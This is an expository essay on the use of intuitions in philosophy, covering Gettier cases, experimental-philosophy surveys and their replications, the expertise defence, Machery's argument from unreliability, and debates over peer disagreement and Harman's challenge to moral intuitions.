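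Gettier's article, which never uses the word "intuition", fits this account quite well. Gettier says it is "clear" that Smith doesn't know, but he immediately explains that the coins in Smith's pocket make the belief true, while Smith relied on a count of the coins in Jones's. Max Deutsch, much like Cappelen, has argued that philosophers support their verdicts on such cases with arguments.

Bengson and Michael Devitt reply that a philosopher can argue for a verdict and still rely on an intuition, just as someone who sees rain can also cite the forecast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bengson adds that the texts Cappelen and Deutsch discuss contain many expressions that plausibly refer to intuitions. Gettier's "clear" might be one of them.

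Conte's studies of political philosophy and the trolley problem support the view that philosophers rely on intuitions. Conte describes philosophers who treat their verdicts on cases as facts to be explained, and then argue for the theory that explains them best. In discussions of trolleys, for example, philosophers often judge that the driver may steer towards one person and that the surgeon may not kill one, and then look for a principle that explains the difference. They can't have based these verdicts on a principle they haven't found yet. They might have had some other argument, but accepting the verdicts before finding a principle makes it more likely that they are relying on intuition.

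David Chalmers thinks that our verdict on Gettier's story is justified without inference, and that we can discover this by thinking about the argument without studying the text. Cappelen answers that this would show how philosophers could argue, not how they do. He also objects to counting a claim as intuitive merely because nobody has inferential support for it. He has no argument for or against the claim that Tottenham is bigger than Oxford, but that doesn't make the claim intuitive. This example refutes a definition of intuitive claims as those that lack inferential support, but it doesn't affect the idea that some claims are justified without inference, since the claim about Tottenham isn't justified at all.

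Cappelen explains many verdicts about cases by saying that people know a great deal they have never put into words. You know that more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, though you have probably never considered it. Kripke described a man who knows nothing about Richard Feynman except that he is "a physicist or something", yet still refers to Feynman when he uses the name. Cappelen thinks readers agree because they know so much about how people use names, even if they would struggle to set it all out. He calls this Socratic knowledge, a term he takes from Weatherson, and denies that it has anything to do with intuition. Bringing it out can take slow and careful thought, and nothing requires us to judge a case quickly.

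This is a good explanation of our verdict about Feynman, and perhaps about Smith, since people have plenty of experience finding out who knows what. It works less well for our verdict about the surgeon. We can learn from experience which acts people condemn, but we can learn from it which acts are wrong only if we trust earlier moral judgements.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet with a liquid that resembles water but isn't H2O, is also a difficult case for Cappelen. Most philosophers judge that the inhabitants' word "water" doesn't refer to the same thing as ours, and Boghossian thinks they do rely on intuition here. Someone could argue for the verdict from the principle that such words refer to the kind of stuff their users have come across, whatever it looks like, but one of the main reasons for accepting this principle is that it gives the right verdict about Twin Earth.

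### "Smith doesn't know" and "it seems that Smith doesn't know"

"Philosophers use intuitions as evidence" can mean that their evidence is what they intuit, such as the proposition that Smith doesn't know. It can also mean that their evidence is the fact that they have the intuition, which is a fact about their own minds.

Gettier's argument uses the proposition that anyone in Smith's position lacks knowledge. If we replaced line 2 with "it seems to me that anyone in Smith's position lacks knowledge", line 3 would no longer follow without a further premise, that what seems true to me in such cases usually is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with critics like Cappelen that most philosophical arguments don't begin with premises about what people find intuitive. Williamson and Deutsch also warn that if philosophers' only evidence were about their own minds, sceptics could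 ask why that evidence should support any conclusion about knowledge or morality.

But an intuition can justify a premise without being mentioned in it. Someone who argues "it is raining, so the match is off" accepts her premise because of what she sees, though the premise is only about the weather. The encyclopedia suggests that philosophers use intuitions in the same way. Having the intuition that Smith doesn't know gives a philosopher prima facie justification for believing that he doesn't, and she then uses that proposition as a premise. If this is right, Cappelen may not be able to tell from Gettier's premises what justified Gettier in accepting them.

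In ethics, too, a critic can grant that philosophers use intuitions to clarify their views, persuade readers and discover ideas, and that they often begin arguments with propositions they find intuitive. She can still deny that they use the intuitions as evidence for those propositions, but then she needs to explain what else justifies philosophers in starting from those propositions.

Nevin Climenhaga argued in 2018 that philosophers do treat having an intuition as evidence, because this best explains how they behave. They tend to believe what they find intuitive. When an intuition conflicts with their theory, they try to explain why people would have it even if it were false. They are also more confident in rejecting a theory when they have several different counterexamples. If their evidence were that Smith doesn't know, rather than their intuition that he doesn't, one counterexample would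 refute the theory and a second would add nothing.

For example, suppose someone begins with a credence of 0.5 in the justified true belief theory, and thinks she is five times as likely to have an intuition like the one about Smith if the theory is false as if it is true. After one story her credence falls to about 0.17, and after a second, independent story to about 0.04. If the second story only replaced the coins with keys, her credence would stay close to 0.17, since any mistake she made about the coins would probably affect her judgment about the keys too.

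A critic can explain the value of extra counterexamples without mentioning intuitions. If someone is only 80 per cent sure that Smith doesn't know, and independently 80 per cent sure of a verdict on another story, there is a 4 per cent chance that both verdicts are wrong. The second story therefore strengthens her case, even if her evidence is about knowledge and not about her mind. This explanation leaves open what makes her 80 per cent sure of each verdict.

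Cappelen has a harder time accounting for philosophers' habit of explaining intuitions away. He calls it "a waste of time" and blames it on the belief, which he considers false, that philosophers rely on intuitions. He may be right about some recent philosophers. But if they explain intuitions away because they think the intuitions count against their theories, they are treating intuitions as evidence, whether or not they should.

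Other philosophers accept that intuitions are evidence but disagree about what they are evidence of. Alvin Goldman suggests that philosophers should study the structure of our concepts, which makes it less puzzling that facts about our minds are relevant. Andow (2020) suggests in *Intuitions about cases as evidence (for how we should think)* that philosophers who appeal to cases are trying to improve our concepts, and that intuitions help to show what an improved concept has to do. Goldman's suggestion fits the case of Smith better than the case of the surgeon, because someone who asks whether the surgeon may kill the woman wants to know more than how people think about wrongness. Andow's project is about how we *should* think, but a utilitarian could then ask why an improved concept of wrongness should fit our intuition about the surgeon.

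### Moving the problem to the premises

Suppose Deutsch is right that Gettier supported his verdict with an argument. We could write it out like this:

1. Smith inferred his belief about the ten coins from something false, that Jones would get the job and had ten coins in his pocket.
2. Nobody can know something by inferring it from something false.
3. Smith had no other way of knowing it.
4. So Smith didn't know it.

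The second premise is a general claim about knowledge, and we can't learn from the story whether it is true. Someone could accept it because it seems true on reflection, but then she would be relying on an intuition about a principle instead of one about Smith. She could also support it with examples, but she would need verdicts on them.

The premise is probably false in any case. In 2005 Ted Warfield described a speaker who counts 53 people in his audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He counted one person twice, so there are only 52. He inferred his conclusion from a falsehood, but he surely knows that he has enough handouts. We could amend the premise to allow for harmless mistakes, but we would have to decide which ones are harmless. Most people are more confident about Smith and the handouts than about any principle that covers both.

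Deutsch calls this the relocation problem, because the intuition seems to have moved from the verdict to a premise. He replies that it isn't a special problem for philosophy, since every argument has premises. Williamson similarly points out that someone who does a long calculation in her head reasons consciously, but relies on some judgements that don't come from conscious reasoning. Psychologists would call those judgements intuitive. In that sense nobody can avoid relying on intuition, so Williamson advises philosophers not to argue about "intuitions" until they have explained what they mean.

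Deutsch and Williamson are right that people in every subject accept some things without argument. But we can check mental arithmetic on paper or with a calculator. To check the premise about inferring from falsehoods, we have to think of more cases like Smith's and judge what the people in them know.

Looking for an argument is still worthwhile, because critics can test a stated premise, as Warfield did. But the argument may not persuade anyone who rejected the original verdict. For example, someone could argue that the surgeon must not kill the woman because it is wrong to kill one person as a means of saving others. A utilitarian who thinks the surgeon should kill her will reject that premise too.

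## What surveys of intuitions have found

Gettier expected his readers to agree that Smith's true belief about the ten coins isn't knowledge, and nearly all philosophers did. But these philosophers had similar educations and had learned from one another which stories to take seriously. Since about 2000, experimental philosophers have presented such stories to students, shoppers and internet users in many countries. They want to know whether other people give the same verdicts, and whether irrelevant factors can change those verdicts.

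### A Buick and a Pontiac

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published surveys of students at Rutgers University. In one story, Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. He is unaware that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that she drives an American car or "only believes" it.

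Most philosophers would say he only believes it, and 74 per cent of the Western students agreed. Most of the East Asian students, and most of those whose families came from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, said he really knows it.

The surveys also used the philosopher Keith Lehrer's Truetemp story. A falling rock hits Charles on the head and changes his brain so that his guesses about the temperature are always right. He does not know this has happened. One day he guesses correctly that it is 71 degrees. The researchers expected East Asian students to care more about the community, so they also used two other versions. In the second version, scientists sent by the elders of the community rewire the man's brain. In the third, a meteor changes the brains of everyone on an island.

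The table gives the percentage in each group who answered "really knows", with the number of students in brackets.

| Story | Western | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill's car | 26% (66) | 57% (23) | 61% (23) |
| Truetemp, rock | 32% (189) | 12% (25) | – |
| Truetemp, elders | 35% (217) | 25% (20) | – |
| Truetemp, whole island | 20% (10) | 32% (31) | – |
| A zebra that could have been a painted mule | 31% (62) | – | 50% (24) |
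| A man whose evidence about nicotine could have been faked, but wasn't | 11% (66) | – | 30% (23) |
| A lucky hunch about a coin | 3% (61) | 0% (8) | – |

The differences over the car, the rock, the zebra and the nicotine were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce differences that large less than one time in twenty. The differences over the elders and the island were not significant, but with groups of 20 and 10 the surveys could easily have missed a real difference. In another version of the zebra story, 33 per cent of people who had never been to college said the man knew, compared with 12 per cent of those who had.

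These results alarmed many philosophers because they suggested that "our" intuitions about knowledge might belong only to educated Westerners. But the samples were very small. If three of the 13 East Asian students who said that Bob knew had given the other answer, the difference over the car would no longer have been statistically significant.

### Who "Gödel" refers to

Kripke used stories about names to argue against the description theory, which holds that a name refers to whoever best fits the description that speakers associate with it. He preferred a causal-historical picture, in which someone first uses a name for a particular person, others pick it up, and it keeps referring to that person even if everything people later believe about him is false.

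In Kripke's best-known story, the only thing most people have heard about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, a famous theorem in logic. But a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. On the description theory, people who say "Gödel" are talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought they plainly aren't, and almost all philosophers agreed with him.

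In *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues gave two stories of this kind, in English, to 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. They expected a difference because psychologists had found that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes. The Western students gave Kripke's answer about 57 per cent of the time, and the Chinese students about 32 per cent. On two other stories, in which nobody fits the description, the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers suggested that these stories may have been too long, or that both groups were reluctant to say that a speaker was talking about nobody.

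Even in the Western sample, 43 per cent of the answers went against a verdict philosophers had thought obvious. But the question may have confused people. It asked whom John, who has heard only of the theorem, is "talking about" when he uses the name. John would say he is talking about the person who proved it, but a reader who knows about the theft might say he is talking about the thief. In the discussion under *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Justin Sytsma reports that he and Jonathan Livengood asked three American samples the original question and got Kripke's answer from only 39 to 43 per cent. Small changes to make clear whose point of view to take markedly changed the answers.

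Later researchers used the clearer wording and still found that East Asians gave Kripke's answer less often than Westerners. Many groups repeated the experiment, and *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results in the first systematic meta-analysis of it. Pooling makes up for small samples, but it can't correct a misleading question that several of the studies share.

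Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, think that researchers should study how people *use* names instead of asking them what names refer to. People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, and they may likewise misdescribe how they use names. When Devitt and Porot had people produce sentences containing names, the results counted decisively against the classical description theories. If they are right, many of the students surveyed may use names correctly every day but have given a wrong answer about what names refer to.

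### Hot and cold water

Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg reported in 2008 that intuitions about Truetemp vary with what people have just read. People who had just read about a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that Charles knew the temperature, and people who had just read about a clear case of ignorance were more willing. Whether Charles knows can't depend on what someone read beforehand, so some of these people must have been wrong.

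This became a standard example of an unstable intuition, but *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports that attempts to reproduce it failed.

### The car story again

The early results about culture and knowledge have held up no better. In *On Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Seyedsayamdost (2015) repeated the 2001 surveys with two groups online and two in person. He found no significant differences between ethnic groups or social classes, even though some of his samples were larger than the originals. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan also found no cultural difference over Jill's car, according to *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. In *On gender and philosophical intuition*, Seyedsayamdost (2014) had already failed to reproduce reported differences between men and women.

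John Turri gave one of the 2001 stories to 27 people in India, but presented it in stages instead of all at once. This time 85 per cent denied that the character had knowledge. Some of the original students may have lost track of which car was which.

Stich, who had helped run the 2001 surveys, then joined larger studies whose results contradicted them. For *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) questioned people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one of their stories, Paul's wife is late getting home. He calls a hospital and learns that it has admitted a woman with her name, so he rushes there. The patient is somebody else, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital.

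The researchers asked two questions about each story. One simply asked whether the character knew. The other asked people to choose between saying that he knew and saying that he felt he knew but didn't actually know. The researchers added this second option because people sometimes say "she just knew it" of someone who was merely certain. Given that choice, between 65 and 95 per cent of people in each country said, for each story, that the character didn't actually know. When simply asked whether the characters knew, most Bengali speakers said that they did. The researchers suspect that this is because *jáná*, the usual Bengali translation of "know", doesn't always distinguish knowing from believing.

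In a later, larger study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues put the hospital story to 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages, and analysed 2,230 of the replies. On the contrasting question, roughly 70 to 90 per cent of people at every site but one denied that Paul knew his wife was in hospital. The exception was a group of only 21 Bedouins in Israel. Answers to the plain question varied much more. Most people in Britain, Brazil and China denied that Paul knew, while most in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said that he did.

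The second question may have raised the figures by offering people an attractive way to deny knowledge. But that can't explain all of them, because in the 2015 study people were far less likely to deny knowledge to a man looking at a red table in good light. A bigger worry is that the researchers excluded anyone who thought the character's belief unjustified, because the intuition concerns *justified* beliefs. In the four-country study, this left 245 of 521 people.

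The 24-site study found no difference between men and women, but it did find that more conscientious people were less likely to share Gettier's intuition. If 80 per cent of the least conscientious shared it, about 60 per cent of the most conscientious would. Older people were also somewhat less likely to share it. Nobody has a good explanation of why conscientiousness or age should matter.

### A squirrel, a barn and a diamond

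Agreement about the hospital does not extend to every story in which someone is right by luck. In one such story, Darrel sees an animal in the woods and correctly names its species. He doesn't realise that it is the only one of its species there, and that the woods also contain many animals of another species that look just like it. Turri and his colleagues found that ordinary people were about as willing to say that Darrel knew as they were when there were no lookalikes.

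Student research teams at 37 sites around the world repeated this experiment with 4,826 people and published the results in 2024. They added a story about Gerald, who points to the one real barn among many fakes, and one about Emma, who picks the one real diamond from a tray of fakes. The table shows how many people said the character knew.

| Character | No fakes nearby | Right by luck, among fakes | Wrong |
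|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma | 35% | 18% | 10% |

In all three stories, luck made people less willing to say that the character knew. But most people still thought that Darrel knew, and fewer than one in five thought that Emma did, although both were right by the same kind of luck. Where people took the survey made almost no difference. The sites were widely spread, but 70 per cent of the participants were white. The figure for Emma was low even when there were no fakes, which suggests that people doubted whether anyone can recognise a diamond by looking. That doubt has little to do with luck.

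Culture may also affect people's responses to some stories but not others. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey compared stories in which a character's evidence is genuine with stories in which it only appears to be. People are usually less willing to say that the character has knowledge in the second kind, but in three experiments some results differed between Americans and Indians.

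### Which results can be repeated

The XPhi Replicability Project repeated 40 published studies in experimental philosophy and got the original result about 70 per cent of the time. According to the analysis on Daily Nous, success depended heavily on what the researchers had varied:

| What varied | Example | Did the results usually replicate? |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the story | Lookalikes in the woods, or none | Yes, at a very high rate |
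| The people who answered | American or Chinese students | Often not |
| The circumstances | Which story people read first | Often not |

Most of the 40 studies examined how people's answers vary with the details of a story. This is encouraging for philosophers who use cases, since they want answers to depend on what happens in the story and not on who reads it or when. But people can respond quite consistently to a detail that has no bearing on the question, so a result that replicates doesn't necessarily show that they are judging well.

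Edouard Machery, who helped write up the project, objected to drawing wider conclusions from it. Only four of the studies compared types of people. In one of the three failures, the original study had found no difference and the replication found one.

He also argued that the repetitions could miss small effects. Published effects tend to be too large, because overestimates are more likely to reach statistical significance. In one of the original studies, people who gave different answers to the Gödel question also differed in another judgement. The team that repeated it used 422 people, almost certainly enough to detect a difference of the original size. If the true difference was half as large, they had only about an even chance of finding it. A difference that small would be roughly the gap between 2.15 and 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Joshua Knobe, another experimental philosopher, replied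 that researchers can't run more surveys to decide whether so small a difference matters to philosophy.

Knobe (2021) argued from the later research that intuitions are surprisingly stable across both situations and groups of people. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Stich and Machery replied that he had chosen his studies selectively and that a wider search shows much variation. They point to reported differences between men and women on moral questions, between East Asians and others on free will, and between philosophers and non-philosophers on knowledge.

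Research on Gettier stories supports Knobe, while research on names supports Stich and Machery. Knobe accepts that the difference over names is real and large enough to matter. The general question of how alike people's intuitions are probably has no answer, because it depends on which intuitions one counts. People would look more alike on a list made up mostly of simple stories about knowledge than on a list drawn from the morality of sex, food and family duty.

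### Testing the experts

Many defenders of intuition argue that surveys of students tell us little about whether philosophers' intuitions are reliable, because trained philosophers read thought experiments more carefully and draw finer distinctions. They compare philosophy to mathematics, where nobody would assess a conjecture by asking passers-by. This argument is called the expertise defence.

The comparison with mathematicians assumes that philosophical training improves intuitions. A chess master improves partly by losing games, but a philosopher who misjudges whether Darrel knows he is looking at a squirrel gets no comparable feedback. Her colleagues may not notice the mistake if they learned it from the same teachers.

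In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied the order of the dilemmas. People tend to judge turning a runaway trolley towards one person more harshly if they have just considered pushing a man in front of it. The order influenced philosophers at least as much as the other groups. It also affected which general principles philosophers later endorsed, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In a second study, in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the effects persisted when philosophers were told to take their time and reflect, and among those who said they already had a settled view.

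These studies are strong evidence against the claim that training protects philosophers from order effects in ethics. If experts can't stop the order of two familiar stories from influencing their judgments, they have less reason to trust their sense that nothing else is influencing them. Training may still make philosophers better at noticing that a story leaves something out, or that two of their own verdicts conflict.

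Some evidence suggests that careful thinkers lean towards the philosophers' answer. The 24-site study tested whether people check their first thoughts, using three questions like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the answer is five.) People who got all three questions right had two to three times the odds of sharing Gettier's intuition, compared with people who got all three wrong. Machery and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had found no such effect. The result also doesn't show that reflecting more would change anyone's mind, because it only compares people who tend to reflect with people who don't.

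### Machery's argument from unreliability

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery argued that philosophers should largely give up the method of cases. One of his arguments goes roughly like this:

1. A judgement is seriously defective if the person forms it in an unreliable way.
2. Philosophers should not make seriously defective judgements.
3. People are unreliable about most of the cases that experimental philosophers have studied.
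4. If they are unreliable about most of those, they are probably unreliable about most philosophical cases.
5. So philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know that people judge it reliably.

The first two premises are hard to reject, so the argument depends on the third and fourth. Machery supports the third by citing the influence of culture, personality, age, order and wording on people's answers. If two groups read the same story and give opposite answers, it seems one of them must be wrong.

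But people who disagree about a case could be answering different questions. Bengali speakers who say that Paul *jáná* that his wife is in hospital and Americans who say that he doesn't "know" it may both be right, because the two words may differ in meaning. This reply is less plausible when people speak the same language and differ only in age or in the order in which they were given the stories. The failed replications also weaken the case for the third premise, since they undercut several of the best-known findings that supported it.

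Critics of the fourth premise say that the cases in the surveys are not a fair sample. Researchers looking for disagreement choose stories that are likely to produce it, and few would ask whether a man who guesses a coin toss knew how it would land. The 2001 surveys did ask this, and almost everyone said no. Machery can answer that the surveys used some of the most influential stories in philosophy. He also thinks that philosophers' cases are unusual by design, so people are likely to misjudge them. That is a reason for caution about judgments of stories involving rewired brains, but Gettier's story about a job and some coins is fairly ordinary.

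In her review of Machery's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, which has the same title as the book, Strohminger suspects that he relies on judgements of the kind he wants to prohibit. She also doubts that the prohibition would change philosophy much, because many influential books hardly use such judgements. David Lewis, for instance, admitted that his theory of possible worlds had counterintuitive consequences and defended it on other grounds. This is a fair point about metaphysics, but moral philosophers who argue from thought experiments about surgeons and trolleys would have to change a great deal.

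### What a tick in a box means

Other objections concern the surveys themselves. Two students who fill in the gaps in a story differently could tick different boxes without disagreeing. A student who assumes Bob knows that Jill would never buy a foreign car, for example, can rightly say Bob knows that she drives an American one. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking what people took to be true in the story, as the hospital studies did, but they can't ask about everything.

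An answer may also fail to report an intuition. People guess, hurry, or say what they think the researcher wants. On Bealer's view, a rational intuition also presents its content as necessary, and nobody in these studies had to say whether Bob *couldn't* have known. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich anticipated this objection and replied that if philosophers' own reactions to Gettier's stories are rational intuitions, many other people evidently don't have them. The reply would be stronger if the 2001 figures had been replicated, but a weaker version still holds, because even at the sites with the most agreement, about one person in ten sided with Paul.

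Alexander and Weinberg are critics of intuition, but they think the case against it should not rest on a measure of reliability. To measure reliability, a researcher would have to know the right answers, which philosophers disagree about. She would also need a representative sample of cases, and there is no list of all cases to draw one from. A source can also be reliable overall but unsuitable for a particular job. A bathroom scale accurate to within a pound, for example, is good enough for most purposes but not for weighing out a dose of medicine.

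Surveys can still set an upper limit on how many answers are correct. If equal numbers of the Western and Chinese students had answered the Gödel question, about 44 per cent of the answers would have agreed with Kripke and 56 per cent would not. No more than about 56 per cent could then have been correct, whichever answer is right. Agreement doesn't set a similar lower limit, because if 90 per cent deny that Paul knows, it may be the other 10 per cent who are right.

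### How large an effect would matter

A difference between groups can be statistically significant and still too small to affect an argument. Suppose people's verdicts on a story are right 85 per cent of the time, and asking the questions in an unfavourable order reduces this to 80. A philosopher who started out undecided, and who considers her own verdict as reliable as theirs, should be only slightly less confident in it as a result, at 80 per cent instead of 85.

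The loss is greater if her argument depends on several verdicts all being right. The table assumes that the verdicts are independent.

| Chance that each verdict is right | Chance that all of four verdicts are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 81% |
| 85% | 52% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 60% | 13% |

If Gettier's verdict is correct, the figures on conscientiousness would mean a drop in accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent. A single verdict from a very conscientious person would then still be some evidence, but a theory that relied on four such verdicts would probably be wrong somewhere. When an effect moves people close to 50 per cent, as with the Gödel question, a single verdict is almost no evidence.

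Small effects matter most when a philosopher argues from a difference between two cases. Suppose 60 per cent of people say that the driver may turn the trolley and 50 per cent say that a bystander may do the same. The philosopher might look for a moral principle that explains why drivers have more latitude than bystanders. But if everyone read about the driver first, and whichever case comes first gains ten points, the order explains the whole difference and no moral principle is needed.

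## Disagreement and explanations that undercut intuitions

People who excuse the trolley driver only because they read his story first would excuse him whether or not he had done wrong, so their verdict is no evidence of whether he did. An intuition supports a claim to the extent that people are more likely to have it if the claim is true than if it is false. If they are four times as likely to have it, the intuition multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, and if they are equally likely to have it either way, the odds don't change.

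The measure concerns what someone should expect before she knows the answer, so the condition "if it is false" makes sense even for the many philosophical claims that, if true, could not have been false. A student who multiplies 74 by 23 can sensibly ask how likely she would be to get 1,702 if the answer were something else, even though the product could not have been different.

Disagreement can add evidence against a claim, while an explanation of where an intuition came from can show that the intuition was never much evidence for the claim.

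### Judges who disagree and judges who agree

Suppose a judge answers a certain kind of question correctly 80 per cent of the time, saying "yes" to 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. Her "yes" is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it should raise an undecided listener's confidence in the claim from 50 per cent to 80. If a second judge with the same record says "no", his answer is four times as likely if the claim is false, and the listener's confidence should return to 50 per cent.

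How much agreement among judges should persuade us depends on why they agree. The table shows how confident an undecided listener should become after hearing only "yes" answers. Separate judges each work out their own answer. Pupils all repeat one teacher, who is right 80 per cent of the time. In the last column, the judges work separately, but there is a one in ten chance that a shared bias makes them all say "yes" whatever the truth.

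| Number who say "yes" | Separate judges | Pupils of one teacher | Judges who may share a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 80% | 66% |

In the last column, agreement among ten judges supports the claim less than agreement among two. Ten independent judges would all say "yes" to a true claim only about one time in nine, so when all ten do, the listener should suspect the bias.

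### Two people at a window

Richard Feldman imagines two people looking out over a college lawn. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle, and the other seems to see nobody there. Each knows that the other is honest and has equally good eyesight. Feldman thinks that once they have compared reports, both should suspend judgement about whether the dean is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same may be true of people whose philosophical intuitions conflict.

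Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a general view of this kind, which philosophers call conciliatory. On this view, a person who disagrees with someone equally well placed to judge should move her confidence towards the other person's. In his best-known example, two friends often split restaurant bills in their heads, and when they disagree, each is right as often as the other. This time, one calculates that they owe $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks they should now be about equally confident in the two answers.

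Defenders of the steadfast view hold that a person may sometimes keep her belief in such a case. Thomas Kelly asks why she shouldn't treat the disagreement as a sign that her friend has misjudged the evidence this time. Christensen replies that it is equally a sign that she has misjudged it. If their watches are the same make, have equally good records, and show 4:10 and 4:20, she has no reason to trust her own more. Before doing the sum, she would have said that if they disagreed, she and her friend were equally likely to be wrong, and getting an answer gives her no reason to think otherwise. Christensen concludes that she should decide who is more likely to be wrong without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

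This rule still lets her dismiss some answers. If her friend says that each of them owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, she can stay confident that he is wrong. Christensen says this is because checking a share against the total is much safer than mental arithmetic, and her friend evidently hasn't done it. He argues that the strength of her conviction isn't what entitles her to dismiss her friend, using the example of two people who can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime and are almost always right. When they disagree about a number, both should become less confident, however clear the answer still looks to each of them. The disagreement between Ross and Sidgwick is similar, except that we could find out who was right about the number.

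Philosophers who disagree about a theory may still have the same intuitions. Functionalists hold that anything organised in the right way has a mind, whatever it is made of. Ned Block objected that if the population of China were organised to work like a brain, the nation would still not feel anything. According to the encyclopedia, functionalists don't usually deny having this intuition. They try to explain it away or change their theory to fit it. Similarly, a utilitarian who feels that it would be wrong for the surgeon to kill the healthy woman shares that intuition, even though she rejects it.

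### When "you don't see it" is a fair reply

If someone fails to see a well-camouflaged moth on a tree, that gives us little reason to doubt that it is there. Similarly, an opponent may lack an intuition because she has not understood the claim. Someone who has misread Ross's principle about promises would reject it whether or not it was true, so her dissent is no evidence against it. In extreme cases, such as when someone denies that one and one are two, we have more reason to suspect a misunderstanding or a joke than to doubt the sum.

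Fanselow (2011), in *Self-Evidence and Disagreement in Ethics*, considers how far moral philosophers can use this reply. He grants that people may need more than intelligence and information to judge moral questions well, such as emotional maturity or the ability to notice what matters in a situation. He thinks we may disregard a clever, well-informed man's opinion about how to treat women if the man keeps making demeaning remarks about them. But he doesn't think Ross's followers can dismiss Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who denies that we have prima facie duties, in the same way. Dancy doubts that anyone has defined such duties coherently, and this doubt doesn't suggest that he fails to see what is wrong with dishonesty.

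Fanselow is surely right about Dancy, but his other example needs more support. If our only evidence that the man lacks moral sensitivity is that he disagrees with us about women, he can say the same of us. We need evidence that doesn't assume our view, for instance that he misremembers what women said in a meeting, or excuses conduct in his friends that he condemns in women. Then we can explain his opinion by faults he would recognise in anyone else.

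Sidgwick's fourth condition, that nobody equally credible should disagree, reflects the same concern. In a passage Fanselow quotes, Sidgwick says that conflict with an equally credible mind "necessarily reduces me temporarily to a state of neutrality". Fanselow defends a weaker principle. If someone knows that her *epistemic peers* (people with roughly equal ability, evidence and desire for the truth) reject one of her beliefs, she needs some further reason for it. Suppose pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley strikes her as wrong but strikes a peer as permissible. Her immediate reaction is no longer enough to justify her belief. She might regain her justification by finding a principle that explains the verdict, such as the principle that we may sometimes cause harm as a side effect but not as a means.

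This principle is compatible with some moral claims being self-evident. Understanding Ross's principle might give everyone prima facie justification for believing it, which those who know about the disagreement then lose. But they would need a further belief to restore it, which would also need justification. If that further belief is a moral belief that peers also reject, the regress starts again. Fanselow concludes that moral beliefs can't serve as foundations, and that moral philosophers should look for reflective equilibrium instead.

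One response to disagreement is to choose less controversial foundations, such as the claim that it is wrong to take pleasure in another person's pain. Fanselow replies that J. L. Mackie and other nihilists deny every moral claim, including this one. But a few dissenters don't cancel out a large majority. If four independent judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time say "yes" and a fifth says "no", the odds are still 64 to 1 in favour of "yes". Also, Mackie denied the claim because of a general theory about morality, so he could have denied it even if cruelty seemed as wrong to him as it does to everyone else.

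Widespread agreement among competent people could be the further reason that Fanselow asks for. Since "most competent people agree" is not a moral claim, it doesn't restart the regress of moral beliefs. But agreement gives little support if everyone's moral intuitions come from a single source that has nothing to do with their truth.

### Harman on explaining moral intuitions

Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral intuitions differ from scientific observations in how we explain them. To explain why a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, we normally have to suppose that a particle went through it. To explain why someone thinks the surgeon must not kill the healthy woman, we only need facts about the person's upbringing and psychology. Whether the killing would really be wrong seems, in Harman's words, "totally irrelevant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument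 roughly as follows:

1. Apart from beliefs about her own experiences and thoughts, a person is justified in believing only what helps to explain them best.
2. Moral claims do not help to explain them best.
3. So nobody is justified in believing moral claims.

Nicholas Sturgeon rejected the second step. He argued that if a wrong act had not been wrong, it would also have differed in some other way, and then we often wouldn't have thought it wrong. For example, if some boys had been stroking a cat instead of hurting it, nobody would have condemned them. This fits ordinary cases fairly well, but according to the encyclopedia, it probably doesn't extend to imaginary ones. Sturgeon also assumes that our judgements respond to the features that really make acts wrong. A man who despises foreigners could similarly say that he wouldn't have thought a woman's suffering unimportant if she hadn't been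 foreign, even though being foreign doesn't make her suffering unimportant.

Pust rejects the first step because it rules out too much. People seem at least as justified in believing some necessary truths about knowledge or possibility as in believing many reports of experience, yet few think they need those truths to explain their own states of mind. The step also rules itself out, because a principle about justification doesn't explain anybody's experiences either.

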